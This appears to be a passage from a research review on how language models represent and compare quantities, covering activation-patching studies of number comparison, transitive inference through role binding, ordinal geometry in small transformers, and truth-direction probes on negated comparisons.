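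The direction after layer 15 is the closest thing here to a relational encoding, since it represents how the two numbers compare, not the size of either. The researchers fitted it on cases where the first number differed. It worked every time in those cases, but only 66% of the time when the second number differed. If it were the model's only record of the result, it should have worked equally well in both cases, so the model probably stores part of the result elsewhere.

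The two stages also overlap a little. When Hindupur and colleagues trained a direction to carry the second number in layer 13, it partly encoded the outcome of the comparison, so they used the main axis of variation in the hidden states for v₂ instead. This means some of the comparison happens before head 14 does its copying. They don't claim that the pathway they found is necessary, and the model may well reach the same answer in other ways.

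### Comparing three numbers

With three numbers, the model could sort them all, but it seems to do something simpler. At each new number, it works out whether this is the largest so far and stores the answer as a yes-or-no flag. At the third number, it again adds up a direction for each size,

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂) + v₃f₃(y₃),

and MLP neurons again compare within limited ranges before combining the results.

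In the list 50, 70, 60, the second number gets a "yes" because it is the largest so far, and the third gets a "no". In 50, 60, 70, both get a "yes", and in 70, 50, 60, both get a "no". In every case, the largest number is the last one with a "yes", or the first number if there isn't one. Hindupur and colleagues hypothesize that the model may read the flags this way. They did find an attention head in layer 20 that attends from the end of the prompt to the largest number.

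The evidence for three numbers is weaker than for two. Patches often didn't change the answer, so the researchers measured how much they shifted the scores. Changing the second number's size had little effect at the third number's position, probably because the model had already compared the first two. The flags mark the largest number, but after 70, 50 and 60 they don't show whether 50 or 60 came second. A model that uses this method to find the longest of three rivers may not have worked out which of the other two is longer.

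### When the model has to remember the values

The question "Was Cristiano Ronaldo born before Lionel Messi?" contains no numbers, so the model has to recall both birth years. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested whether models use stored values to answer such questions. They took 5,000 people and places from the database Wikidata, kept those whose birth year, death year or latitude the model could state correctly, and paired them in yes-or-no questions.

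They looked for the values with partial least squares, a relative of ordinary regression. It finds the directions along which the hidden states and the birth years vary together most strongly. This is useful when each hidden state contains thousands of overlapping numbers. Five such directions accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the values, for each of the three properties. The researchers then took the strongest direction, v, and pushed the hidden state h at the second name along it:

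h ← h + α v/‖v‖

The number α sets the size of the push. Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, so the correct answer is "yes". If the push moves Messi's birth year back to 1980, a model that relies on this direction should switch to "no".

| Model and property | States the value correctly | Compares correctly | Effect of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, birth year | 72% | 76% | Flips many more answers than a random push, in the first half of the layers |
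| Llama 3 8B, death year | 67% | 75% | Much the same |
| Llama 3 8B, latitude | 72% | 56% | Only a little stronger than a random push |
| Mistral 7B, birth year | 75% | 67% | Peaks around layer 11, gone by about layer 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, birth year | 41% | 58% | Peaks around layers 3 and 12, gone by about layer 16 |

Each percentage is for the best of ten prompts, and the prompt's wording affected the scores a lot. On one prompt, Qwen2.5 7B scored under 4% on the comparisons. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required format.

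The latitude result is the most useful check in the table. Llama 3 8B recalled latitudes about as well as birth years, and researchers could read the latitudes from its hidden states, but its accuracy was close to chance when it compared them. Shifting the hidden states along the latitude direction also had little effect. So two values can be readable from a model's hidden states even if the model doesn't use them well in a comparison.

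For birth and death years, the pushes show that something along the direction affects the answer, but the measure is fairly crude because El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer, whichever way it changed. If a push makes the second person older, it should turn some "yes" answers into "no" and leave the existing "no" answers alone. A direction that only made the model more inclined to say "no" would produce the same pattern. Beating a random direction doesn't rule this out. A good test would be to push the first person's birth year, which should have the opposite effect.

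El-Shangiti and colleagues describe a two-step process in which the model extracts the values and then uses them to answer. They have evidence for the first step, and they found that the yes-or-no answer for birth and death years was easy to read at the end of the prompt. But they didn't trace how the model gets from the values to the answer, so the study doesn't show whether Llama 3 8B adds two remembered birth years into a plane, as Qwen2.5 does with numbers it reads.

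*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* studies a small, artificial transformer model that retrieves two values before comparing them. It can do both lookups in the same layers, using the same store of facts, because neither lookup depends on the other. It seems plausible that large models do something similar, but the small model was trained only on such facts, so it is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

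### Do other models use the same circuit?

Most of the evidence for the comparison step comes from one model, so it matters whether others work the same way. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, student workshop, July 2026) compared six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. The prompts were questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", each paired with a version that swapped the two numbers. Every model got at least 98% right.

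In each of the four Qwen models, one or two attention heads in the middle or later layers affected the answer much more than most others. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, patching head 5 of layer 24 recovered 37% of the difference between the "yes" and "no" prompts, and head 7 recovered 20%, while the next best head recovered 7%. The outputs of these heads separated the "yes" prompts from the "no" prompts, and pushing the outputs along the separating direction often flipped the answer.

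Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B were different. In Gemma, the best head recovered only 8%, and several others recovered nearly as much. In both models, the "yes" and "no" prompts were already separate in the hidden states before the layer with the best head, so the head was probably passing on a result the model had computed earlier. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that models can compare numbers equally well using different mechanisms.

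This is reasonable, but the contrast may be smaller than it looks. For the Qwen models, the researchers argue that the important heads create the "greater than" signal, because the two kinds of prompt weren't yet separate in the state entering that layer. However, they looked only at the two directions in which the states varied most, so they could have missed a comparison that lies along a direction with little variation. They also tested the heads at the end of the prompt, where a head could be copying a comparison already made at an earlier token. In Qwen2.5-7B, their best head is in layer 18, whereas Hindupur and colleagues found a finished comparison at the second number by layer 15. The simplest explanation that fits both studies is that the layer-18 head copies the finished result to the end of the prompt. This is only a guess, because the two studies' prompts ask different things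 and the versions of the model may differ too.

Llama and Gemma differed from the Qwen models in more than family. Bhardia and colleagues used versions of Llama and Gemma with extra training to follow instructions, and don't describe their Qwen models that way. Llama also splits a four-digit number into fewer tokens than Qwen does, but Gemma's tokens line up with Qwen's, so tokenization can't fully explain the different results. The results show that a list of important heads from one model shouldn't be expected to transfer to another. They are much weaker evidence about whether Llama and Gemma start from two values, since a model could do that with many heads or few.

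### Numbers with units

Quantities with units complicate the picture. Suppose a prompt gives the Danube's length as 2,850 km and the Rhine's as 1,230,000 m. A model could convert each into a single length and compare the two. On a logarithmic scale, though, it could also compare the numbers with each other and the units with each other, and then add the results:

log(n₁s₁) − log(n₂s₂) = (log n₁ − log n₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

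Here n is the number and s is the size of the unit in metres. In base 10, subtracting the Rhine's logarithms from the Danube's gives about −2.64 for the numbers and 3 for the units. The total is about 0.36, which is positive, so the Danube is longer. Both routes always give the same answer, so we can tell them apart only with evidence from inside the model.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports evidence that Qwen3-4B-Base compares metric lengths using the difference between their numbers and the difference between their units, more than the two full lengths. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for both sets of variables at the last token of the second unit. In every layer they report, patching the two differences changed the answer as predicted more often than patching the full lengths did. Patching the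 full lengths still did better than chance, so the model seems to represent them to some extent.

This means that the "values" the model compares needn't be complete lengths. It may compare the numbers and the units before it has worked out how long either river is. It still has to read both numbers and both units before it can find any differences, so this doesn't support the idea that the model starts from a ready-made relation.

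For plain numbers in a prompt, the best-supported account is that the model first represents both values and then computes which position has the larger one. The evidence is strong for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of two-digit numbers. For remembered values such as birth years, there is fair evidence that the model represents both values, but very little that it then compares them in this way.

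## How does a model hold a comparison it has only been told?

A model that reads "Alice is older than Beth. Beth is older than Carol." can work out that Alice is older than Carol. The sentences give no ages, so the model has no numbers to compare, unlike Qwen2.5 when it picked the larger of 60 and 10. Psychologists call working out how two items compare from a series of comparisons that links them transitive inference.

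A model could make the inference by inventing a scale. While reading, it might put Alice at 3, Beth at 2 and Carol at 1, then compare 3 with 1 when asked about Alice and Carol. This would be a two-part encoding with made-up values. Alternatively, it could store the two statements as links and join them when needed, which is closer to a relational encoding.

The most direct evidence comes from the October 2026 study by Qin and colleagues. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in 14 settings. Eight of the settings involve an order: age, height, speed, company rank, exact age differences, and three kinds of position (east–west, north–south and ahead–behind). The rest include family trees and networks of genes. Each prompt contained two statements and one question, such as "Is Carol younger than Alice?", and the model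 had to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" without writing out any reasoning. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters did well in most settings. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on associations with particular names.

### Swapping Beth for Eve

Qin and colleagues call their method a mosaic experiment, because it pieces together hidden states from several prompts. It is a form of activation patching that replaces a token's hidden states in every layer at once, so the researchers don't need to know which layer holds the comparison. With ages, the main experiment goes like this:

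1. Run the model on "Alice is older than Beth. Beth is older than Carol" and save all the hidden states.
2. Do the same with "Daisy is older than Eve. Eve is older than Fiona".
3. In the saved states from the first prompt, replace those at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve".
4. Make the model answer questions about Eve from this mixture.

As in the river version of this test, attribute tagging predicts that the model will still treat Eve as younger than Daisy. Identity–structure binding predicts that the model will put Eve in Beth's role and treat her as younger than Alice.

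The answers supported binding. The published results cover Gemma 3 27B in every setting and all 11 models on family trees, and the pattern held wherever the model could do the task. Models don't seem to use attribute tagging to store a relation they have only just read about. It was a reasonable guess, since earlier work suggests that they store facts from training in roughly that way.

The models also behaved as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the second statement. In the family-tree version, where the first prompt says that Alice has daughter Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, Gemma 3 27B answered that Eve's daughter is Carol. But the researchers had left the second "Beth" unchanged, and no sentence in either prompt connects Eve with Carol. The model must have recorded that the daughter in one statement and the mother in the other are the same person, because two separate mother–daughter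 pairs linked only by the name "Beth" would not connect Eve with Carol. Qin and colleagues describe this with three symbols, △ → □ → ○, to which the model attaches names. After the swap, both "Beth" and "Eve" belong to the middle symbol, so we would expect the model to divide its probability between them when asked who Alice's daughter is, and Gemma 3 27B did.

The researchers also ruled out the explanation that the model only stores which word came where and interprets the list once it has processed the question. Transformers receive information about each token's position, so the researchers swapped the states of "Alice" and "Beth", which gave each name the other's position. They also added blank tokens before the statements so that they could record "Alice" at the position where "Beth" normally appears, and vice versa. The answers changed little in either test.

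However, as with invented rivers, the swap can't distinguish roles from made-up values. If the model gave each person a value, Eve would bring a 2 from her own trio and still fit between Alice at 3 and Carol at 1. The swap also doesn't show whether the role means "the middle one in age" or "the second person mentioned", because both prompts name people from oldest to youngest. A second prompt with the converse wording, "Fiona is younger than Eve. Eve is younger than Daisy", would help, since Fiona would be the first person mentioned and the youngest.

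### Name plus role

If the model simply adds a role vector to a name vector, as in the formula given earlier, a swap vector taken from one name should work for any other. Qin and colleagues computed one by putting Daisy at opposite ends of two prompts. She is the oldest in "Daisy is older than Eve. Eve is older than Fiona" and the youngest in "Fiona is older than Eve. Eve is older than Daisy". The swap vector is the difference between her hidden states:

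δ = h(Daisy, youngest) − h(Daisy, oldest)

They then added δ to the states at "Alice" in the original prompt and subtracted it from the states at "Carol", which should make Carol the oldest and Alice the youngest. For family trees, Gemma 3 27B answered as if the two women had changed places.

Qin and colleagues report exceptions only in the ordering settings, and they give the three spatial ones as examples.

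| Ordering setting (Gemma 3 27B) | Swapping roles with δ | Editing a name's keys | Keys and values that were enough to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | no exception named | no exception named | 4.0% |
| Height | no exception named | no exception named | 5.5% |
| Speed | no exception named | exception | 1.4% |
| East–west | exception | exception | 2.1% |
| North–south | exception | exception | 1.7% |
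| Ahead–behind | exception | no exception named | 4.0% |
| Exact age difference | no exception named | no exception named | 1.7% |
| Company rank | no exception named | no exception named | 0.8% |

"No exception named" is weaker than "it worked", because Qin and colleagues list examples and may have left some out. The last two columns are from a later experiment on keys and values.

They suspect that the spatial exceptions come from copying. By the time the model has read past "library" in "The library is east of the museum", attention heads may have copied the library's role to the next few tokens. Adding δ at "library" would not change those copies, so the model would have two conflicting records of the role. This is plausible because the model did use information at later tokens in the north–south setting. Changing the copies as well would test this explanation. If copying is the cause,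 a model might use the same additive code for positions as for ages, and the experiment would have changed too little of it.

The swap would also succeed if the model gave each name an invented value, because moving Daisy from 3 to 1 is the same change as moving Alice to Carol's place. A successful swap therefore can't show whether the model adds a role or a value to a name.

### Joining the links early or late

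To separate them, Qin and colleagues changed one link and left the other alone. The exact age differences make the clearest example. Take these two prompts:

- **First prompt:** "Alice is one year older than Beth. Beth is one year older than Carol."
- **Second prompt:** "Alice is one year younger than Beth. Beth is one year older than Carol."

Both prompts include the same sentence about Carol, but if the model places each person on a scale as it reads, her position differs between them. With Alice at 0, Beth is at −1 and Carol at −2 in the first prompt, while Beth is at +1 and Carol at 0 in the second. Qin and colleagues call this prospective composition because the model combines the links before it sees a question. In retrospective composition, the model stores only "Carol is one year younger than Beth" and combines it with the other link when someone asks about Alice.

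The researchers copied the second prompt's states, from the second "one year older" through "Carol", into the first prompt. If those states contain Carol's place on a scale, she is now at 0, the same age as Alice. If they contain only her link to Beth, she is still two years younger than Alice.

The answers mostly followed the first prompt, which supports retrospective composition, and Qin and colleagues report similar results across the 14 settings. This is the best evidence in their study against an invented scale, though it is weaker in some settings. With plain "older" and "younger", the second prompt doesn't determine whether Alice or Carol is older, so a model with a scale should switch from "yes" to "unknown". But these models don't reliably answer "unknown" even when an unaltered prompt leaves the question open, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the links are separate. Prompts that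 give exact age differences avoid this problem, because a model with a scale should answer that Alice and Carol are the same age.

Some answers did fit a scale, most clearly in the family-tree test when the researchers reversed the roles of the two prompts for Gemma 3 27B. In the receiving prompt, Beth was the mother of both Alice and Carol. The transferred states came from a prompt in which Carol was Alice's granddaughter. The model answered two questions as if Carol were Alice's granddaughter, but its answer to another still fitted the original prompt. Its answers about Beth and Carol also got worse, even though Beth was Carol's mother in both prompts. A scale of generations would explain that, but a leftover copy of the old link between Alice and Beth wouldn't. The original prompt puts Beth one generation above Alice and the transferred states put Carol two below Alice, so Beth and Carol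 would be three generations apart.

Llama 3.1 70B also produced an exception on family trees. When Qin and colleagues plotted its hidden states, those at the second "daughter" depended on both links, while those at the last name seemed to depend mainly on the latest one. They also mention occasional shifts toward a scale in some ordering settings, but don't show them. So the models may well record both the separate links and their combined result. Nobody knows why a model uses the separate links for some questions and the combined result for others.

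### A false memory that works in one direction

Qin and colleagues found an edit that changes a model's answers in only one direction. If the model stored "Alice has daughter Beth" as a single relation, an edit to that relation should change the answers in both directions.

The edit uses a detail of how attention works. From each hidden state, an attention head computes a key and a value. The key determines how much attention later tokens give to that position, and the value is the information they get from it. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model would have to:

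1. find Beth's role from her name, using keys that contain the name;
2. follow the structure from Beth's role to her mother's;
3. find the name that belongs to that role, using values that contain the name.

To check this, the researchers replaced some keys and values with their averages over 100 prompts with different names, which removes the names and keeps the structure. The model still answered well when names survived only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones. It failed with the opposite arrangement, as the steps above predict. The researchers then removed names from as many keys and values as they could. In Gemma 3 27B, keeping names in about 200 of them, roughly 1% of the total, was enough for the family-tree questions. Age comparisons needed 945 and height comparisons 1,297. The model doesn't depend on exactly these keys and values, because at some stages of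 the pruning the discarded ones were also enough.

The researchers then replaced the values that hold Alice's name with values from Daisy's prompt. Gemma 3 27B still answered Beth when asked who Alice's daughter was, but it answered Daisy when asked who Beth's mother was. Qin and colleagues call this contradiction a "unidirectional false memory". It happens because the question about Alice's daughter uses the keys for Alice and the values for Beth, which were unchanged, while the question about Beth's mother uses the edited values for Alice.

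This rules out a simple kind of relational encoding, in which the model stores the whole fact, names included, as one item and reads it from either side. Both questions may well still rely on a single stored link, △ → □, because the edit changed a name and left the middle step alone. Testing this would require reversing the link between the two roles and checking whether both answers change together.

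Yes-or-no questions gave a different result. When the researchers replaced the keys that hold Alice's name, Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" both to "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and to "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?" Both names are already in the question, so the model can turn each into a role and compare the roles without looking up a name at the end.

All the ordering settings used yes-or-no questions, so nobody has yet shown that an edit can make a model name Daisy as the person older than Beth and still name Beth as the person younger than Alice. The closest result came by accident, when editing the keys gave unexpected answers about speed, east–west and north–south. In each case, Qin and colleagues point them out for only one of the two questions they plotted, and they suspect that redundant copies outside the edited set are responsible. Whatever the cause, storing comparisons this way doesn't guarantee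 matching answers to a comparison and its converse, which matters for the contradictory answers that models sometimes give to reversed questions.

### Cells in a grid

A task without comparisons also provides evidence for labels that don't depend on names. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B short texts that state several facts about each person or object. For example, Sean (person 1) comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose (person 2) was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Birthplace is relation 1 and residence is relation 2, so "Berlin" belongs in the cell (2, 2).

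Dai and colleagues could predict both numbers from the hidden state at the place name using partial least squares, the regression method that El-Shangiti and colleagues used for birth years. The predictions were most accurate in the middle layers. The states form a rough grid when plotted along the two main directions, with people along one side and relations along the other.

The model also uses the grid. The question took the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so that the model couldn't answer by finding a matching phrase and copying the next word. The researchers moved the state at a place name to 10,000 sampled points on the plane and recorded how strongly the model favoured that place as the answer. This preference was strongest in the correct cell and fell off smoothly outside it. Shifting the relation number by one made the original answer less likely and the answer from the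 neighbouring cell more likely. Disturbing the state along random directions had little effect.

A comparison could fit into such a grid. In "Alice is older than Beth", "Beth" would go in the cell for the first person and the first relation. This is a kind of tag that identifies Alice by number instead of by name, so it would pass the swap test that ordinary tagging fails. If Eve is person 2 in her own prompt, she stays person 2 after the transfer, and the statement about person 2 and Carol now applies to her. The tests with blank tokens don't rule out a grid, because blanks change the names' positions in the text but not their order.

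But the grid leaves out much of the logic of comparisons. Dai and colleagues number the relations by order of appearance, so "relation 1" could be "older than", "younger than" or "lives in". Nothing in the grid makes "older than" transitive, or prevents Alice and Beth from each being older than the other. A model that used cells for comparisons would need another step to apply that logic.

### Networks that learn a line

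Animal experiments support the idea of an invented scale. Pigeons, rats and monkeys can learn a series of neighbouring pairs, A over B, B over C and so on, and then choose correctly between B and D, which they have never seen together. They may do this by placing the items along a mental line and picking the one further along, which is a simpler and more plausible explanation than a pigeon reasoning from premises.

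The main evidence is the symbolic distance effect, in which comparisons become easier when two items are further apart in the order. If the random error in each item's position is as large as the gap between neighbours, the formula given earlier predicts that neighbours will be ranked correctly about 76% of the time, and items two apart about 92% of the time. A learner that works out the order by linking one comparison to the next should instead find items harder to compare the further apart they are.

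Small transformers can learn such a line too. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer networks with about 50,000 parameters on a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 invented items. With 15 items, a network was trained on only the 14 neighbouring pairs, each in both orders, and then tested on all the pairs further apart. At its best, it did this well, and its vectors for the items had formed a line. Their positions along the main axis had a correlation of 0.96 with the hidden ranks. The network was also more confident about distant pairs, even when it got nearly every pair right.

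Singh has a neat explanation for the line. Suppose the network scores each item by a weighted sum, s = w · h, where h is the item's vector and w has length 1, and ranks the item with the higher score first. Training on neighbours demands only that each score exceed the next one by some margin γ. Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks a network's parameters, then favours the shortest vectors that meet this demand. Any part of h at right angles to w makes the vector longer without changing the score, so it disappears, and all the vectors end up on one line. Gaps wider than γ also make the vectors longer than they need to be, so the items are evenly spaced around zero. For the three women, this gives

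s(Alice) = γ, s(Beth) = 0, s(Carol) = −γ.

The difference between Alice and Carol is then 2γ. The network ranks this pair correctly without having been trained on it, and with twice the margin of the pairs it was trained on. The distance effect follows from the items' positions on a line.

The real networks match this only roughly, because items at the ends were further from their neighbours than items in the middle were. Singh attributes this to an end item's position being constrained by one neighbour rather than two, but that is also true in the simplified problem, whose solution is evenly spaced. The cause must be something the simplification leaves out. With further training, both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated. Singh reports the figures from when that accuracy peaked, so they show the networks at their best.

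Singh then looked for axes that order items by rank in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which learned its orders from ordinary text. The strongest correlation with rank was about 0.81 for digits but only 0.41 for months, perhaps because December is followed by January. Digits, months and words for size each had a separate axis, so Singh found no sign of a general axis for "more". Singh did not test whether the model uses these axes. The results also cover only orders learned in training, so they don't show how the model represents a comparison given in a prompt, such as one between three strangers.

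Geerts and colleagues compared the two situations directly in 2025. Their small transformers formed a scale when one order stayed fixed throughout training, and copied answers from the prompt when each prompt gave a new order. The copying used induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier match for the current input and copy what came after it. An induction head can find "Alice is older than Beth" when the question is about Alice and Beth, but it has no match for Alice and Carol if the prompt never compares them directly.

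The result changed when the researchers first trained a network to fit straight-line relationships, using examples of inputs and outputs whose underlying weights changed with every prompt. Given new orders to read, with no further training, the network could now compare items that weren't neighbours, did better on more distant pairs, and arranged the pairs by distance in its hidden states. So a transformer can build a scale from a prompt, at least if its training has prepared it to. But the networks that learned to compare distant items by practising on them showed no distance effect, so correct transitive answers are not evidence of a scale.

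Geerts and colleagues also tried to get seven large language models to use a scale. They told the models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Every model except Gemma 1B, the smallest, did better with the line. The difference was larger when the order in the prompt contradicted real-world knowledge, so the models couldn't just recall the answer. The circle may account for part of the difference by making the task harder, since a circular order isn't transitive. The result suggests that models can make some use of a line when a prompt proposes it, but it doesn't show that they normally do.

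### Reading from a scale or following a chain

Russin and colleagues argue that people and language models use both a geometric and an algebraic strategy. In the geometric strategy, a learner builds up ordered representations through experience and reads the answer from them. This requires a lot of learning beforehand, but each answer then takes little work. In the algebraic strategy, the learner goes through the stated relations one at a time, which takes more work per question but works for an order it has just been told. A learner should therefore use the geometric strategy for familiar orders and the algebraic one for new orders, and the distance effect should reverse between them.

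In one test, 40 people each learned an order of seven items with feedback. They compared those items more accurately when the two were farther apart in the order. On new items, with the relations displayed, their accuracy fell with distance and they took longer to answer. Most of the large language models showed the same reversal. When Russin and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, 18 of 19 used more reasoning for more distant pairs in the invented orders.

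The two strategies also seem to use different parts of the network. Erasing the rank direction in Qwen3-32B damaged its recalled comparisons of US states. Russin and colleagues also switched off 32 attention heads that attended to the relevant statements while the model reasoned. This reduced its accuracy after reasoning but had little effect on recall.

Most of the evidence for a line comes from different conditions than most of the evidence for links. Singh's networks, and those of Geerts and colleagues that learned a scale, saw one order thousands of times, while the models that Qin and colleagues tested read theirs once. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 orders of the same items and showed that the training data can determine which method a network learns. When a few orders dominated, the networks memorized them and did worse with new orders in the prompt. When all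 the orders were equally common, they memorized less and did better with new orders, and somewhere in between they could do both. Ordinary text should also push a language model toward both methods. Russia has more people than Norway in nearly every document that compares them, so a stored scale is useful, but Alice is older than Beth in one story and younger in the next, so the model has to use the order in the prompt.

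Russin and colleagues note, however, that two earlier studies of language models found the ordinary distance effect that a scale predicts, with distant pairs easier, even when the order appeared only in the prompt. Differences in models or prompts may explain the conflicting results, but it isn't settled that models show the reversal for orders they have just read.

Accuracy that falls with distance doesn't prove that a model has no scale, because the model might have started one without finishing it. Russin and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of layers limits how many steps a model can take before it must answer. This limit could stop a model from placing everyone on a line, just as it could stop it from following a long chain. Random error alone wouldn't cause the fall. If a model built a scale link by link and each link added an independent error of size σ, the total error over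 d links would be about σ√d. The distance itself grows in proportion to d, so distant pairs would still be easier.

Qin and colleagues examined the hidden states themselves, so their study is the better evidence that models store separate links. But they used only two links at a time, connecting three people. That is too few to measure how accuracy changes over longer distances, and a model that joins two links on demand might handle six differently. For chains of six links, almost all the evidence about large language models still comes from their answers.

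## Does a model treat a comparison and its negation as opposites?

The mosaic experiments used affirmative statements such as "Alice is older than Beth". The rival encodings can lead to different mistakes on negated statements such as "Alice is not older than Beth", so negation is another way to tell them apart. Researchers have studied negation in language models in some detail, but mostly with sentences that don't compare anything.

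### What "not" should do to each encoding

A model that compares two values handles negation automatically, because "not longer" just means shorter or equally long.

A model is more likely to mishandle negation if it represents a comparison as plain claims about each object. If it treats "A is longer than B" as "A is long and B is not long", the negation means only that at least one of those claims is false. Both objects could be long, neither could be long, or only B could be long.

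| Is A long? | Is B long? | "A is long and B is not long" | Negation of that conjunction | "A is not longer than B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | false | false |
| yes | yes | false | true | depends on the lengths |
| no | no | false | true | depends on the lengths |
| no | yes | false | true | true |

The last two columns differ when both rivers fall on the same side of the standard. With a standard of 1,000 km, for example, the model would accept both "The Danube is not longer than the Rhine", which is false, and "The Rhine is not longer than the Danube". It would thus in effect treat the two rivers as equally long.

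Klein's account of comparatives avoids this problem, because "not longer" means that there is no comparison class in which the first river counts as long and the second doesn't. A negation test can therefore detect a model that uses a fixed standard, but it can't distinguish a model that adjusts its standard from one that compares lengths.

If a prompt says only that "Alice is not older than Beth", the two could be the same age. A model rules that out if it gives them made-up values, such as 1 for Alice and 2 for Beth, or the roles "younger" and "older". It would then answer "yes" to "Is Beth older than Alice?", when the right answer is "unknown". This would be hard to test on the models in the mosaic experiments, because they often failed to answer "unknown" even without negation.

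### How researchers find a truth direction

Most of the evidence about negation inside models concerns truth directions. A truth direction is a direction in hidden-state space along which true and false statements separate. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a simple way to find one:

1. Give the model short statements, some true and some false, one at a time.
2. Save the hidden state at the end of each statement, usually at the full stop.
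3. Subtract the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones: θ = μ(true) − μ(false).
4. Score new statements by θ · x, where x is the hidden state after subtracting the overall average, and classify positive scores as true.

They chose the full stop because of a patching experiment. They took the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from a version about Toronto. In Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of states affected whether the model labelled the statement true. These were at the city's name, at the end of the statement, where a summary of the whole sentence would be, and at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

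A probe that separates true from false statements may have learned something other than truth. For example, it could label "The city of Beijing is in China" correctly by detecting that "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated. Negation is a good check because "The city of Beijing is not in China" contains the same association but is false. Negation also separates truth from how likely the text is. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B gives to a statement about a city's location has a correlation of 0.85 with the statement's truth, but −0.63 when the statement contains "not". The model gives France a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

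### "Larger than" and "smaller than"

Two of Marks and Tegmark's datasets consist of comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They used the 45 numbers from 51 to 99 that aren't multiples of ten, written as words. Each number appears with every other number in both orders, which gives 1,980 "larger than" statements and 1,980 "smaller than" statements.

These sets don't contain the word "not". Replacing "larger" with "smaller" doesn't negate a statement, because the negation is also true when the numbers are equal. It doesn't produce the converse either, because that also requires swapping the numbers. But Marks and Tegmark left out equal numbers, so "smaller" and "not larger" have the same truth value for every pair they used. Their results therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes the two.

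They plotted the hidden states for both sets together, along the two directions in which the states varied most. The three sizes of LLaMA-2 gave different pictures:

- **7 billion parameters.** The statements clustered by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".
- **13 billion.** True and false statements separated, but in opposite directions. The direction that ran from false to true for "larger than" ran from true to false for "smaller than".
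- **70 billion.** True and false statements separated along a common direction in both sets.

Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models represent more abstract features. For comparisons, we can work out what the less abstract feature might be. Let s be 1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it is smaller, and let w be 1 for the word "larger" and −1 for "smaller". Then

truth = s × w,

where 1 means true and −1 means false. A hidden state that contains only s will separate true from false in both sets, but in opposite directions, exactly as in the 13-billion-parameter model. The feature s could be a finished comparison, like the direction that Hindupur and colleagues found after layer 15 of Qwen2.5, or a probe could be reading it from two separate values.

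A common direction requires more than representing s and w separately, because no weighted sum of them has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A linear probe can't detect ties from two separate parts for the same reason. So the 70-billion-parameter model must have combined the comparison with the word. It's still unclear whether it started from two values, because a truth direction shows whether the sentence is right, not how the model worked that out.

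The plots show only the most prominent features, and the 13-billion-parameter model also seems to have a more general truth direction. For both this model and the largest one, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the two comparison sets. The probes correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, which they couldn't have done using a feature specific to numbers.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models use these directions by adding θ to the hidden states of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. They measured the effect on a scale like the patching fraction, where 1 means that the model judged a false statement to be true as confidently as it normally judges true statements to be true, or the reverse.

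| Statements used to find θ | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| City locations with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

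Adding "smaller than" statements made the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model more accurate on Spanish words but much less effective at changing the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it. The direction in the last row had a large effect even though it came from text with no truth values. They suggest that this is because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) for the Spanish statements.

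All the numbers in the table come from changing the model's judgement of Spanish vocabulary. The experiment shows that a direction learned from comparisons can affect judgements about something else, but it doesn't show what the model uses when it judges a comparison.

### Truth and polarity in other sentences

A sentence's polarity is whether it is affirmative or negated. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes that researchers train on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. They approximate the hidden state at the end of a sentence as

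a ≈ μ + τt_G + τpt_P.

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P is sensitive to polarity, so it points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds the sum t_G + t_P, but true and false negated sentences differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe transfers depends on the product of these two directions:

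(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe tends to classify negated sentences correctly. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated sentences from false ones, and if t_P is longer, it gets them backwards. This fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements with and without "not" were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

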